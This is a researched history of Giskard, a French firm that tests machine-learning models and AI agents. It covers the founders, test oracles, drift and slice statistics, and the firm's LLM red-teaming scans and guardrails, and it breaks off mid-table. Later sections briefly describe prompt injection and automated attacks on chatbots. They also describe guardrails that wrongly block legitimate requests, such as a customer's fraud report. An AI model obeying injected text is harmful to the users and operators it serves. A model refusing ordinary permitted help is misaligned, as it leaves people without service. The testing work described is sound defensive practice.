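# Giskard: the founding and company history of a Paris AI testing firm

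## Who founded Giskard and what problem they set out to solve

Giskard is a French company that makes software for testing and protecting AI agents, which use large language models to take actions as well as answer questions. Its customers include BNP Paribas, Michelin and the medical-booking service Doctolib, according to *Alex Combessie*, ai-PULSE's conference biography of one of Giskard's founders.

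The company began in 2021 with a narrower focus on models that make one kind of prediction, such as whether a payment is fraudulent. Its founders wanted these models to be tested as routinely as ordinary software is.

### Why a trained model is hard to test

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. If a function adds 20% tax to a price, a tester can enter 100 euros and check that the result is 120. Testers call the expected answer, or whatever supplies it, a test oracle.

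A fraud model contains no written rule of this kind. Engineers give a training algorithm thousands of past payments, each labeled fraudulent or honest, and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the labels reasonably well. *The ML Test Score* (2017), a paper by Breck, Cai and three other Google engineers, compares this to compilation, the step that turns a programmer's text into a program that runs. A model is built from training data as well as code, so bad data can produce a faulty model even when the code is correct. And nobody can tell from inspecting the finished model what it should answer for a new payment.

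Programs without an oracle are an old problem. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) traces the term "non-testable" to work by Weyuker in 1982, and argues that machine learning makes the problem worse because the same input can produce different outputs over time. Such changes mostly affect models that engineers keep retraining. A fraud model that isn't retrained will usually give the same payment the same score every day, but the tester still has no rule for what that score should be.

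Data scientists partly address this by holding back some of the past examples, running the model on them and counting how often it is right. But an average can hide poor results for particular groups. Breck and colleagues give the example of a model whose overall accuracy rises by 1% while its accuracy for one country falls by 50%, so they recommend a separate score for each important data slice (a subset such as one country's users). Once the model is in use, the right answers may also come late. A bank may learn only weeks afterwards that a payment was fraudulent.

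Testers can also build several systems to the same specification and treat any disagreement between them as a sign of error. This is expensive, and separate teams can make the same mistake. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes a cheaper method that uses "metamorphic relations", or rules about how outputs should relate to one another. For instance, if two payments differ only in the customer's first name, their fraud scores should probably match, whatever the correct score is.

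Someone still has to decide which relations should hold. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that many desirable properties are hard to state formally and require domain knowledge, and some researchers even argue that the end user is the only possible oracle. A fraud investigator, for example, may immediately spot an absurd prediction that the data scientist who trained the model misses. Giskard's developers later described a similar difficulty in *The testing framework dedicated to ML models, from tabular to LLMs*, writing that the situations worth testing depend on the domain and "are often infinite".

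### From Capgemini to Station F

Alex Combessie and Jean-Marie John-Mathews met in 2015 at Capgemini, a French consulting and technology services group. Combessie (2021) describes how they met in *How did the idea of Giskard emerge?*, a series of short blog posts from September and October of that year. Combessie was a young strategy consultant who wanted to understand the technical work behind the slides, and John-Mathews was a young data scientist who wanted to see real business problems. Combessie had previously studied civil engineering at the École des Ponts ParisTech and worked in finance at the accounting firm EY and the bank Natixis.

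Combessie then went back to school to become a data scientist, partly because of John-Mathews's example, and joined Dataiku, which makes software that companies use to build data and AI projects. Combessie spent five years there, working mainly on language and time-series models for large companies, some of them in healthcare and finance, according to Scaleway's *AI and the quality conundrum, with Giskard.AI’s Alexandre Combessie*. John-Mathews left Capgemini for Thales, the defence and electronics group, and later left to do a doctorate in AI ethics.

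That research expressed some scepticism about technical fixes. In *From reality to world. A critical perspective on AI fairness*, John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué (2022) borrow a distinction from the sociologist Luc Boltanski, for whom "reality" is the order that institutions have established and "world" is everything that happens, including what that order leaves out. They argue that most criticism of unfair models stays inside "reality" because it compares results across demographic categories that institutions themselves produced. The limits of corrections based on these comparisons lead to more radical responses, which change the format of the data itself. They warn that fairness correction can come to absorb criticism instead of answering it, and they call for new models of responsibility for companies. Christine Balagué later invested in Giskard.

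John-Mathews (2022), writing alone, discusses interpretability, the attempt to explain why a model gave a particular answer, in *Some critical and ethical perspectives on the empirical turn of AI interpretability*. John-Mathews argues that computing methods and testing environments help to form power relations such as sexism, so the choice of test is itself an ethical matter. The paper ends with two possible futures for ethical AI, one with more external regulation and one with a freer market in explanations. Neither paper sets out a plan for a company, but they show that one founder had thought hard about the assumptions behind fairness tests.

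The two friends met again for drinks by the canals in Paris. Combessie recalls that both had stories of failed AI projects and thought poorly of the available tools. In September 2021 he left Dataiku to work on Giskard full-time with John-Mathews. Combessie (2022) reported in *Wishing y’all a happy & healthy 2022!* that by the end of the year they had a legal entity, a website, a first tool called AI Inspect for examining models visually, and a place in the Founders program of Station F, the large start-up campus in Paris.

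According to company biographies, Giskard was founded in Paris. CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research projects it funds, lists an address in Pantin, a town just outside the city's north-eastern edge. Giskard's *Privacy Policy* lists the company under its legal name, GISKARD AI, with a registration in the Pantin trade register and a head office in the tenth arrondissement of Paris.

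### Two founders or three

Combessie's accounts differ on how many people founded the company. His post of 30 September 2021 and his review of that year describe two founders. *Giskard closes its first financing round to expand Enterprise offering* (Combessie, December 2022) lists three people who "created Giskard": Combessie as chief executive, John-Mathews as chief product officer and Andrei Avtomonov as chief technology officer. *Giskard's collaborative open source platform helps developers build better AI products*, in the trade publication Data Phoenix, also lists three co-founders. Avtomonov's profile on Product Hunt, a site for launching software, gives his title as "Co-founder and CTO of Giskard".

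Other pages again list two founders. The investment firm Elaia, which led that first financing round, lists only Combessie and John-Mathews as the entrepreneurs. Giskard's team page lists the same two as co-founders and co-chief executives, and someone else as chief technology officer.

Combessie and John-Mathews probably started the company in 2021, and Avtomonov, who had joined by December 2022, probably received the title of co-founder along with the technical post. Start-ups often give that title to an early senior colleague. If so, the recent biographies are right about 2021 but omit someone the company once presented as a founder.

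### The argument for the company

The autumn 2021 posts together make a case for founding Giskard, although Combessie never set it out in one place. It starts from the complaint the founders shared by the canal, that AI projects had failed because data scientists and business staff misunderstood each other. Combessie names no project and gives no count, so this premise rests on two people's memories. The research on test oracles makes it plausible, since people outside the technical team often know what a right answer looks like. When Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 machine-learning teams at Google, they found a different kind of misunderstanding, between groups of engineers. Several teams assumed that the larger service supplying their data would catch any problem in it, and several others assumed that the engineers of the larger system they fed into would notice their errors.

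The second complaint was about tools. In a post on Giskard's blog, Combessie describes connecting Dataiku's software to more than 20 AI services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Combessie spent months working on data formats, and built a visual interface and tried some random pictures only at the end of the project. The services classed My Little Pony posters as sexually explicit, missed some of the people in group photographs and could not count sheep. A handful of pictures is too few to establish an error rate, but the story shows how quickly a person can spot a fault by looking at a model's outputs, which was the purpose of AI Inspect.

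Google provides better evidence on tools. Teams there usually tested new models on a small share of traffic when their release software made that easy, and one team without such software found the process so painful that it vowed never to repeat it. Few teams tested the whole path from raw data to working model, partly because they trained their models with improvised scripts and manual steps. So tool quality seems to affect how much people test. But some teams had never heard of tools that Google already had, and a new product alone does not fix that. The CORDIS record also describes existing AI quality tools as insufficient, but applicants supply these project summaries, so the record only repeats the company's own claim.

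The argument about standards came from Combessie's own career. Structural engineers check every calculation for a bridge, auditors verify a company's accounts line by line, and software firms have rules for writing and testing code. Combessie asked why AI had no established quality standards. The posts mention two efforts under way, one at the LNE, the French national testing laboratory, and the other ISO 42001, an international standard then in preparation. The premise that AI lacked established standards was roughly right for 2021. In February of that year the LNE announced government funding for a general platform for evaluating AI, according to ActuIA, a French trade magazine, so even a national laboratory was still building its equipment. The comparison with bridges is inexact, because an engineer can calculate the load that a beam must bear, whereas a fraud model has no such figure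 until somebody chooses an acceptable error rate. ISO 42001 deals with how an organisation manages its AI and sets no pass mark for a model.

Google's engineers had already written down what to check. The ML Test Score, which Combessie names as an inspiration, consists of 28 tests, seven in each of four groups: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. Some are simple. A data test might verify that every adult's recorded height falls between one and ten feet. A model test might block a release if the error rate on any important data slice reaches 5%, or if it has risen by a percentage point since the previous version. A team earns half a point for each test that it runs by hand and documents, and a full point for each test that runs automatically and repeatedly. It adds up the points within each group, and the lowest of the four totals is its final score:

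score = min(data, model, infrastructure, monitoring)

The highest possible score is therefore 7, and Breck and colleagues describe anything above 5 as exceptional. A team that automates all seven monitoring tests and does nothing else scores 0, which on their scale means "more of a research project than a productionized system".

Combessie admired the rubric but thought it hard to apply in companies without engineers as well trained as Google's. Giskard was meant to make "Test-Driven Data Science" available to everyone. The phrase is adapted from the programmers' practice of writing the test before the code. The post offers no evidence about other companies, and Breck and colleagues meant their list to be useful to beginners too. Their results still lend Combessie some support. No more than 80% of the Google teams used any one test on the list, even though Breck and colleagues describe Google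 as valuing rigorous testing. One team discovered that a thousand-line file that prepared its model's inputs had no tests. Another had no way to notice if its worldwide service was giving bad predictions in a single country. If teams at Google left such gaps, smaller firms with fewer specialists probably left more, although neither Combessie nor Breck and colleagues had measured this.

The case ends with Combessie's account of a personal failure. In about 2017, Combessie spent a year building a first complete AI system for live use, then added monitoring: input checks, performance thresholds, and scores for drift, meaning gradual change in the data or in what they predict. The results appeared on a dashboard and went to stakeholders by email. Combessie handed the system to other data scientists and moved on. Four years later, it turned out that changes in the inputs had gone unnoticed, the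 model's performance in use did not match its performance in development, and few people looked at the dashboard.

Combessie drew three lessons from this. Metrics should make sense to business staff, who cannot do much with a drift score. People stop looking at dashboards after a few months, so the system has to send alerts, but few enough that people keep reading them. Somebody also has to be on duty to act on the alerts.

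This is one system, described by the person who built it, and nobody was looking after it properly, so it cannot show how well-staffed monitoring would have done. The individual faults, however, were common. The ML Test Score includes a test for changes in the systems that supply a model's data, and another for whether results in development predict results in use. Breck and colleagues single out a problem closely related to Combessie's, in which the code that prepares data for training and the code that prepares it in live use compute different values for what should be the same input. This mismatch had caused failures for many Google teams, and the test for it was among those that teams ran least often.

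## Testing classical machine-learning models, 2021 to 2023

Between 2021 and 2023, Giskard released three tools for classical machine-learning models, which are trained to make one narrow kind of prediction. AI Inspect let a person examine a model by hand, AI Test ran checks chosen in advance, and an automatic scan looked for faults that nobody had thought to check for.

### AI Inspect and AI Test

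*Quality Assurance for AI models*, Giskard's early guide to AI Inspect, describes how a user could upload a model with some data, open a record, change its values and see the prediction change on the screen. For example, a fraud model might give a 900-euro payment from Spain a 20% chance of being fraudulent, but 70% when an investigator changes the country to Portugal. If the investigator sees no reason for the increase, they can leave a comment on that payment, and the data scientist can later open the same case.

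AI Inspect also charted which inputs had pushed a prediction up or down. *Giskard*, a copy of the release notes published by the software-security firm Safety, mentions two methods for this, SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, so the country might account for 40 points of a score and the amount for 10. LIME makes many small changes to one record and fits a simple model to the results. Someone who knows the business still has to judge whether the explanation makes sense.

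AI Inspect dates from 2021. The citation details of an early Python package, Giskard's *Inspect your AI models visually, find bugs, give feedback*, give the same year. In January 2022 AI Inspect was still a closed-source online service with three early adopters: Webedia, CrossData and TheFork. Combessie (2023), in *Giskard's retrospective of 2022... And a look into what's coming in 2023!*, admits that offering it this way held back adoption. The company then made its code open source. A third-party directory page, *Giskard OSS*, dates the code repository from 6 March 2022.

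AI Test was meant to stop the next version of the model from repeating a mistake, which a comment about one payment does not do by itself. According to the product description in *Giskard*, an OECD catalogue entry that the OECD does not vet, business staff comment on sensitive cases and the team then converts their comments into tests that a computer can run. For example, the complaint about Portugal might become a rule that changing only the country must not move the score by more than ten points. The team can then apply the rule to thousands of payments whenever it retrains the model.

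In *Giskard's new feature*, Combessie (2022) announced an open beta of AI Test on 3 June 2022 and planned the public release for the end of that month. The release notes list AI Test as the main addition in version 1.0.0. It came with ready-made tests for accuracy on chosen data slices, invariance to changes such as typos and synonyms, and drift.

For inputs that fall into categories, one of the drift tests used the population stability index, which compares each category's share of the old data with its share of the new:

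PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

If card payments fall from 80% to 60% of the total and bank transfers rise from 20% to 40%, the two terms are about 0.06 and 0.14, and the index is 0.20. The test would fail with a limit of 0.1 but pass with a limit of 0.25. For numerical inputs such as amounts, AI Test offered the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A bank can run these drift tests without waiting for correct answers, but they don't measure whether the model works any worse on the new mix of payments.

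In March 2023, version 1.4 added slices that users defined themselves. Rivera Campos (2023), in *Giskard 1.4 is out! What's new in this version?*, explains that a data scientist wrote a short Python function to select the rows of interest and could then ask a business expert about them. To find a problem this way, someone still had to suspect the right group first.

### The automatic scan

Giskard released the scan with the beta of Giskard 2 in late spring 2023. The announcement comes after an article on a European Parliament vote of 11 May in the company's list of blog posts, and by 9 June a developer was responding to a user's criticism of the scan's statistics.

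Giskard's *Tabular model scan* describes how to scan a model. The data scientist supplies a table of test data with the correct answers, preferably in raw form so that rules in the results use original values, such as "amount above 1,000 euros", rather than rescaled ones. The data scientist then wraps the model in a function that takes rows of the table and returns predictions. One command runs all the detectors and produces a report, and another turns the problems in the report into a test suite for later models.

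The scan looked for these main kinds of fault, shown here with invented examples:

| Fault | Meaning | Example in a fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Poor performance on a slice | The model does clearly worse on one group of records than overall. | It misses most fraud in payments made at night. |
| Lack of robustness | A small change that should not matter alters the prediction. | Putting the payment note in capitals turns "honest" into "fraudulent". |
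| Bad calibration | The model's stated confidence does not match how often it is right. | Of the payments it scores at 90%, only 60% are fraudulent. |
| Data leakage | The model has information in testing that it would lack in real use. | The table has a refund column that staff fill in after confirming fraud. |
| Unequal treatment | The prediction changes with a person's gender, nationality or religion when it should not. | Changing "Mr" to "Ms" in the payment note raises the score. |

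To find weak slices, the software first computes a loss for every row, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the truth. By default, it then uses a decision tree to split the rows repeatedly by simple rules and find groups with high losses. Giskard's *Tabular & NLP Detectors* lists a default reporting threshold of a 5% deviation from the model's overall score.

The detectors for robustness and unequal treatment rely on metamorphic relations. They alter the text in a record, run the model again and count how often the prediction changes. In Giskard's example, "She is such a talented singer" becomes "He is such a talented singer", and a sentiment model should give both sentences the same answer. Giskard documents only text changes for these detectors, so they would be of little use for a fraud model that uses only numbers. Unequal treatment by such a model would show up only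 as a weak slice, and only if the table recorded gender or nationality.

A model's overall accuracy can hide poor performance on one slice of the data. Suppose a fraud model is right on 95% of 10,000 payments, so it makes 500 errors. On one slice of 500 payments, perhaps large transfers to new recipients, it is right only 70% of the time. That slice produces 150 errors, which is 30% of the total from 5% of the payments. On the other 9,500 payments, the model is right 96.3% of the time, which keeps the overall figure high.

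Other researchers were also looking for groups of data on which a model performs poorly. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) present a method for finding these groups, or slices, automatically. They give the example of a car detector that fails on vintage vehicles, and describe the search for such slices as critical but often overlooked.

Giskard's users received scan reports such as *5 issues detected*, which covered a model that classified short texts with a balanced accuracy of 0.929. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on each class, so a fraud model cannot score well by calling every payment honest. On the 201 texts containing "van", the score fell to 0.735, about 21% lower, and a data scientist could read those texts to look for a cause. The scan also flagged texts of 61 to 69 characters, where the score was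 7.6% lower. There is no obvious reason for a model to struggle at exactly that length, so this result may have been due to chance.

### False alarms

Even a model that is equally good everywhere will do worse on some slices of the data by chance. A statistical test gives each slice a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model were no worse there. Reporting every slice with a p-value below 0.05 carries a 5% risk of a false alarm for each slice where the model is no worse. Testing 100 such slices produces about five false alarms, and if the slices are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.4%.

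The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which two statisticians published in 1995, makes the limit stricter when there are many tests. The user picks a tolerable share of false alarms, q, and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. The procedure finds the largest rank k for which

p-value at rank k ≤ (k ÷ m) × q

and reports the slices from rank 1 to rank k. With 100 slices and q at 5%, the limit is 0.0005 for the smallest p-value, 0.0010 for the next, 0.0015 for the one after that, and so on. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0012, 0.009 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05. A plain 5% cut-off would report five slices. Benjamini-Hochberg reports three, because 0.009 is above its limit of 0.0020 and 0.02 is above its limit of 0.0025.

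On average, at most 5% of the reported slices will then be false alarms. This guarantee holds when the tests are independent or related in certain ways. It is less secure in a scan because slices often overlap. The procedure can also discard real faults, especially in small slices.

Giskard added an option to test the statistical significance of the scan's findings after a Reddit user complained. In the issue *More rigorous evaluation of significance of performance metrics*, Giskard developer mattbit (2023) acknowledged that the scan tried many combinations of slice and measure without correcting for the number tried, which could lead to "a high number of false positive detections". Two weeks later the option was available but off by default, because statistical tests were awkward for measures such as balanced accuracy, which the report on short texts used. In October mattbit reopened the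 issue with the note "Not completed yet". A staff member cited the option in the 2023 launch thread on Product Hunt's *Giskard* page, but Giskard's documentation marks it as experimental.

Most users therefore relied on the 5% threshold, which ignores the size of a slice. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and is no less accurate on a particular slice of 100 payments. It should make about five errors in that slice, and ten would trigger an alert. That happens by chance about 3% of the time, but almost never in a slice of 500 payments. False alerts are therefore mainly a problem with small slices, and a search for the worst groups will tend to pick out slices that did badly by chance.

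The critic, who posts on GitHub as kddubey, also argued in the same thread that when software examines hundreds of combinations, the largest drops it finds are probably overestimates. kddubey suggested checking alerts on a second test set and asked whether Giskard had ever measured how many of its alerts were worth worrying about. The replies that kddubey quotes include an assurance that statistical significance was "always pretty high", but no false-alarm rate. Running the generated test suite on the same data does not show whether an alert is a false alarm, since it will find the same gap again.

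Giskard kept working on these tools during an EU-funded project that ran from September 2023 to June 2024. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the company completed AI Inspect with automatic detection and added AI Test to its enterprise product. It has since stopped actively developing features for tabular and predictive text models, according to Giskard's *Tabular ML, predictive NLP, and computer vision*. Version 3 of the library, which reached 3.0.1 in October 2026 according to pepy.tech's *giskard*, can still test such models. However, Giskard's *Evals, Red Teaming and Test Generation for Agentic Systems* lists the automatic tabular scan as a version 2 feature with no planned successor.

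### Early users and the sales case

When Giskard announced its first funding round in December 2022, Combessie wrote that a dozen European companies already used the software, including Webedia, CGI, Citibeats, Altaroad and Unifai, but did not say how many paid for it. Giskard (2022) had thanked teams at Citibeats and Altaroad that summer for taking part in usability tests of AI Test.

Anyone could run the open-source version for free on their own machines. The paid version added security features, integrations with other software, and support. Giskard aimed it at larger companies that needed to audit their models.

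The funding announcement argued that such companies faced growing risks. Its main statistic, over 2,000 AI incidents in the AI Incident Database (a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI), was wrong. The database had slightly over 400 incidents in December 2022. The figure of 2,000 matches its number of reports, and several reports can describe the same incident. The trade press repeated the mistake, and Tech.eu's *Helping keep quality in AI industry job one, Giskard raises €1.5 million* called the number "staggering".

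The announcement also attributed a $569 million loss at Zillow, an American property company, to "a robustness bias in its pricing model". Zillow had been buying homes at prices based partly on algorithmic forecasts and reselling them. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business, wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million and forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million for the next quarter. The $569 million figure is the write-down plus the top of that forecast, so part of it was an estimate.

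Zillow blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, and its model was part of the problem. But the company had also chosen to buy thousands of homes quickly on thin margins in an unusual market. Zillow's trouble was closer to drift than to robustness, which in Giskard's scan concerns small input changes that should not matter. A drift test might have given some warning, though it could not have predicted where prices would go next.

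Combessie's last warning was that European law would take 6% of a company's worldwide turnover if a high-risk AI model caused an incident. The figure came from the European Commission's draft of 2021, which set that maximum for banned uses of AI and for breaches of the data-quality rules for high-risk systems. The EU adopted different figures in 2024:

| Breach | Maximum fine in the 2021 draft | Maximum fine in the adopted AI Act |
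|---|---|---|
| Banned uses of AI | €30 million or 6% of turnover | €35 million or 7% |
| Data-quality rules for high-risk systems | €30 million or 6% | €15 million or 3% |
| Most other duties | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities | €10 million or 2% | €7.5 million or 1% |

Large companies face the higher of the two amounts, while small and medium-sized firms face the lower one under the adopted Act. Companies are fined for breaching legal duties, so an incident alone does not lead to a fine. Giskard's announcement singled out fraud detection as the business-critical use, but the Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring.

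The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans applied from February 2025 and most of its penalty rules from August 2025. Under the adopted text, most duties for high-risk AI were to apply from August 2026, and those for high-risk AI in products already covered by their own safety laws from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

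## The move to testing language-model applications and agents

Many of Giskard's classical tests compared a model's prediction with a known answer. This works for a model that scores payments for fraud, because the bank eventually finds out whether each score was right. But a bank's chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM) can give many different correct answers to the same question, so Giskard needed another way to test LLM applications.

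### Why free text is harder to test

Suppose a bank gives customers 120 days from the statement date to dispute a card payment. "You have 120 days from the statement date" and "Report it within 120 days of the date on your statement" are both correct answers. "You have 120 days from the payment date" is wrong, although it differs from the first answer by only one word. A program that scored answers by counting the words they shared with the first would rate the wrong answer above the second correct one.

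The inputs are also unlimited, because customers can type anything. KDnuggets' *Introduction to Giskard* (2023), a sponsored article by the company, gives the example of a chatbot that uses the UN climate panel's report to answer questions. The chatbot should obviously refuse to explain how to make a bomb, but its owner's policy determines whether it should answer a question about ways to harm the environment. The article calls foreseeing such cases "an unending task".

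Rivera Campos, in *Starlet #22 Giskard*, names hallucination and prompt injection among the problems that traditional models don't face. An LLM hallucinates when it presents a false or unsupported statement as fact, such as a refund policy that the bank has never had. Prompt injection is text written to make an application depart from its instructions. A fraud model only produces a score, so it can't invent a policy, and it has no written instructions to override.

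### From third on the list to the main product

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 15 December, in the announcement of Giskard's first funding round, Combessie listed three planned extensions: computer vision, time series and generative AI. The order may mean little, but the company was not yet presenting itself as a tester of LLMs.

Its first product for them, SafeGPT, followed in the spring. A software directory dates the launch to 12 April 2023. That fits Giskard's list of posts, where the announcement falls between the March release of version 1.4 and an article on the European Parliament's vote of 11 May. Giskard promised a browser extension that would spot errors and biases in ChatGPT's answers, along with a monitoring dashboard. Readers could only join a waitlist, so the announcement is better evidence of the company's plans than of what it had built.

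The beta of Giskard 2 came out soon afterwards. Giskard said the beta worked with LLMs, but the faults listed in the announcement were still the classical ones, such as overconfidence and data leakage. By the summer, the company was reporting an improved LLM scan.

Giskard launched the full version 2.0 on 9 November 2023, according to Product Hunt, a little over eleven months after ChatGPT. Five days later, TechCrunch's *Giskard’s open-source framework evaluates AI models before they’re pushed into production* (2023) introduced the company as a start-up working on a testing framework for LLMs. The software also tested models built on tabular data, and the main example on its package page was still one that predicted which passengers survived the Titanic. The Product Hunt launch post listed computer vision and time series as still to come, so Giskard had added support for generative AI before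 either.

Giskard 2 had three main parts. The free library contained the scan and the tests, the paid Hub let teams compare models, edit tests and share results, and LLMon monitored LLM applications in live use. LLMon charted the applications' outputs over time and could send alerts to a messaging tool such as Slack, which suited Combessie's earlier lesson that people stop looking at dashboards. According to Data Phoenix, LLMon was then an early-access beta that worked only with OpenAI's models.

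### How the 2023 scan worked

A developer connected the application to the scan and described in plain words what the application did, such as answering questions about a climate report. The software generated inputs to suit the description, sent them to the application and recorded the answers. It then evaluated the answers with either a simple rule or a second LLM, which at the time was GPT-4.

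*Testing for Large Language Models*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes several of the tests. To check robustness, the scan put a prompt in capitals, removed its punctuation or added typos, and flagged any answer that changed substantially. To look for hallucinations, it submitted two versions of the same question, one with a false premise, such as why the climate report suggests that the Earth is cooling. GPT-4 then checked the answers for contradictions.

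Both tests rely on metamorphic relations, as parts of the classical scan did, so neither needs a correct answer for comparison. They can therefore miss an error that a chatbot repeats consistently, such as the bank's chatbot wrongly telling every customer that they have 90 days to dispute a payment.

The tests for social bias changed more. A Giskard employee explained on Product Hunt that the scan tried to provoke inappropriate answers from LLMs and used another model to judge them, instead of swapping words such as "he" and "she".

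At the launch, another employee listed six categories of risk for LLMs on Product Hunt. The examples here are invented ones for a bank's chatbot:

| Category | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Injection attacks | A customer's message makes the chatbot ignore the bank's instructions. |
| Hallucination and misinformation | The chatbot promises a fee waiver that does not exist. |
| Harmful content | It helps someone plan a fraud. |
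| Stereotypes | It assumes that a customer is a bad risk because of their nationality. |
| Information disclosure | It reveals another customer's balance. |
| Output formatting | It writes a paragraph where the bank's software needs a date. |

DeepLearning.AI's article counts seven issues, including robustness, which is missing from this list.

Scan results could vary from one run to the next, so developers saved the problems a scan found as a fixed test suite. Rewording an application's instructions might reduce hallucinations but make prompt injection easier, which KDnuggets gives as a reason to run the whole suite after every change.

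### When the judge is wrong

A judging model can misread an answer or make the same factual error as the model that wrote it. Even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms if the application rarely fails. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 test answers are bad, and the judge flags 90% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones. It will flag 18 bad answers and 49 good ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alerts will be wrong, and the chatbot will appear to fail 6.7% of the time instead of 2%. The share of false alarms falls when the tests provoke more failures. If 200 of the 1,000 answers were bad, the same judge would flag 180 bad answers and 40 good ones.

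Giskard's *Release Notes* (2026) for the Hub record repairs to one of its judges, the "groundedness" check, but give no error rate for any of them. The check tests whether a set of documents supports an answer. On 24 February 2026, Giskard replaced it with a three-step version that extracts evidence, judges each claim separately and reviews borderline cases. A patch the next day changed how the check calculated its confidence, and Giskard warned that scores might differ. Another patch on 4 March corrected contradictions that could make results inconsistent. Differences between a customer's January and March results may therefore reflect changes in the judge as well as in the chatbot.

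Giskard offers several remedies, the simplest of which is to use ordinary code instead of the judge where code is enough. Its library documentation recommends a text-pattern rule to check that a reply never contains a full card number, and an LLM judge for requirements that need interpretation, such as declining to recommend an investment. In the Hub, users can read the judge's reasons, write their own judging instructions and rerun a check on a saved answer. Since November 2025 they have also been able to hide false alarms and withdraw faulty tests.

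These features help people find individual mistakes. To learn how often the judge is right about a particular chatbot, someone still has to grade a sample of answers by hand and compare those grades with the judge's. The results also depend on which model is the judge. The groundedness check in Giskard's current free library uses GPT-4o mini by default, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, but users can choose another.

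### More models, and questions from documents

In the first half of 2024, Giskard upgraded the LLM scan to work with models from Mistral as well as OpenAI, and with models that users ran on their own machines. Local models suited companies that did not want to send their chatbot's answers to an outside supplier. A later connection to LiteLLM, software that gives many providers' models a common interface, added more suppliers, including Anthropic.

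Giskard also built RAGET, short for RAG Evaluation Toolkit. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches chosen documents for relevant passages, and an LLM then writes an answer based on those passages. Giskard introduced the first version of these tools in release 2.7.2, according to its change log.

The user loads the documents into RAGET, which generates questions, each with a reference answer and the passage that supports it. It might turn the bank's rule on disputes into the question "How long do I have to dispute a card payment?" with the answer "120 days from the statement date". The chatbot answers the same questions, and RAGET compares its answers with the references. RAGET also evaluates the application's parts, which can help a developer tell whether the search missed the right passage or the LLM misused it.

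RAGET thus provides the test oracle that free text otherwise lacks, at least for questions the documents answer. If a document is out of date, its reference answer will be too, and a generated question can misrepresent the passage it came from.

### Version 3 and the testing of agents

AI agents often work over several turns of conversation. Version 2 of the library was badly suited to testing them because it stored test data in tables. A single question fits in a table row, but the meaning of a customer's fourth message may depend on the previous three.

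In *Announcing Giskard OSS v3*, Messiaen and Berenstein (2026) gave this as one reason for a complete rewrite, which they released in beta on 2 April 2026. Their other reason was that version 2 depended on many large machine-learning libraries whose versions often conflicted. In *Giskard v3 is coming!*, mattbit wrote that trying to cover every kind of model had left the code hard to maintain and "frankly hard to use".

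The basic unit of version 3 is a scenario, an ordered series of exchanges with checks between them. For example, a customer might ask about a disputed payment, give its date and then request a refund. One check could verify after the second message that the agent applied the 120-day rule, and another could verify after the third that it did not pay out without approval. The run stops at the first failed check, which shows where the conversation went wrong.

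During the beta, users still needed version 2 for scanning and RAG evaluation. Giskard now marks version 3's testing and scanning packages as stable. The new scanning package replaces the old LLM scan with a "vulnerability scan", which simulates hostile users. It also replaces RAGET with a "quality scan", which uses questions that the documents can answer.

Version 2 remains available, but mattbit wrote that it "will not be maintained". Giskard nevertheless published version 2.19.2 on 6 July 2026, according to the directory page *Giskard OSS*.

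The free library runs in Python. Developers at Mozilla.ai found this too restrictive and built *AIssert*, a wrapper that can run Giskard's scan on applications written in other languages.

The paid Hub moved towards agents earlier. In September 2025, Giskard added a scanner with more than 40 types of probe, which converses with the application and changes tactics when it meets resistance. Version 3.1 of the Hub, released on 3 November 2026, added an "Autonomous Agent Audit", in which Giskard's own AI agents explore the customer's agent, work out what could go wrong in its particular job and then attack it. The customer receives a list of findings, reusable attack scenarios and an overall "AI Trust level".

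### Guards

All of these tests look for faults that developers can then repair. Giskard Guards instead checks an agent while it is dealing with users and can block its next action. Rivera Campos and Combessie (2026) announced it on 30 April 2026 in *Securing AI agents with Europe's first sovereign guardrail platform*.

The company already had the idea in 2023, when a user asked whether Giskard could help prevent hallucinations as well as detect them and a team member replied on Product Hunt that "Mitigation is on our roadmap". In 2024 the company connected its scan to NeMo Guardrails, a product of the chipmaker NVIDIA. Giskard's *From LLM evaluation to continuous Red Teaming* argued that it was "too late" if users were the first to discover a fault in a live system, and a guardrail gives the company another chance to stop a fault that testing missed.

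Guards uses several detectors, some almost instant and others that are slower but take more context into account, according to Tech.eu's *Meet the French startup fixing the guardrail gap holding enterprise AI back*. When a detector finds something unsafe, the system can block the response, notify the developers or log the event. Companies write their rules as code so they can track and reverse changes.

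Guards also inspects an agent's actions. John-Mathews gave Tech.eu the example of a user asking an agent to delete a draft budget. The request looks harmless, but the user may not have the right to delete the file, and a filter that reads only the message cannot detect this. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, by Mozilla.ai, gives this criticism some outside support, noting that most guardrail models check an agent's inputs and outputs but not its inner workings.

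In Giskard's main example of a bad guardrail, a bank customer reports credit card fraud to a chatbot. A generic filter blocks the message because it contains the word "fraud", even though helping this customer is part of the chatbot's job. The false alarm leaves the customer with a compromised card and no answer, which is worse than the developer time a false alarm wastes during testing.

The company says that such mistakes are common, but its main figure appears in two forms. Rivera Campos and Combessie write that up to 40% of *blocked* requests are false positives. Tech.eu reports that guardrails can block up to 40% of *legitimate* requests. These claims are very different. Suppose a chatbot receives 9,900 legitimate requests and 100 malicious ones, and its guardrail blocks 90 of the malicious ones:

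| Meaning of "40%" | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of all blocked requests that were legitimate | Share of legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
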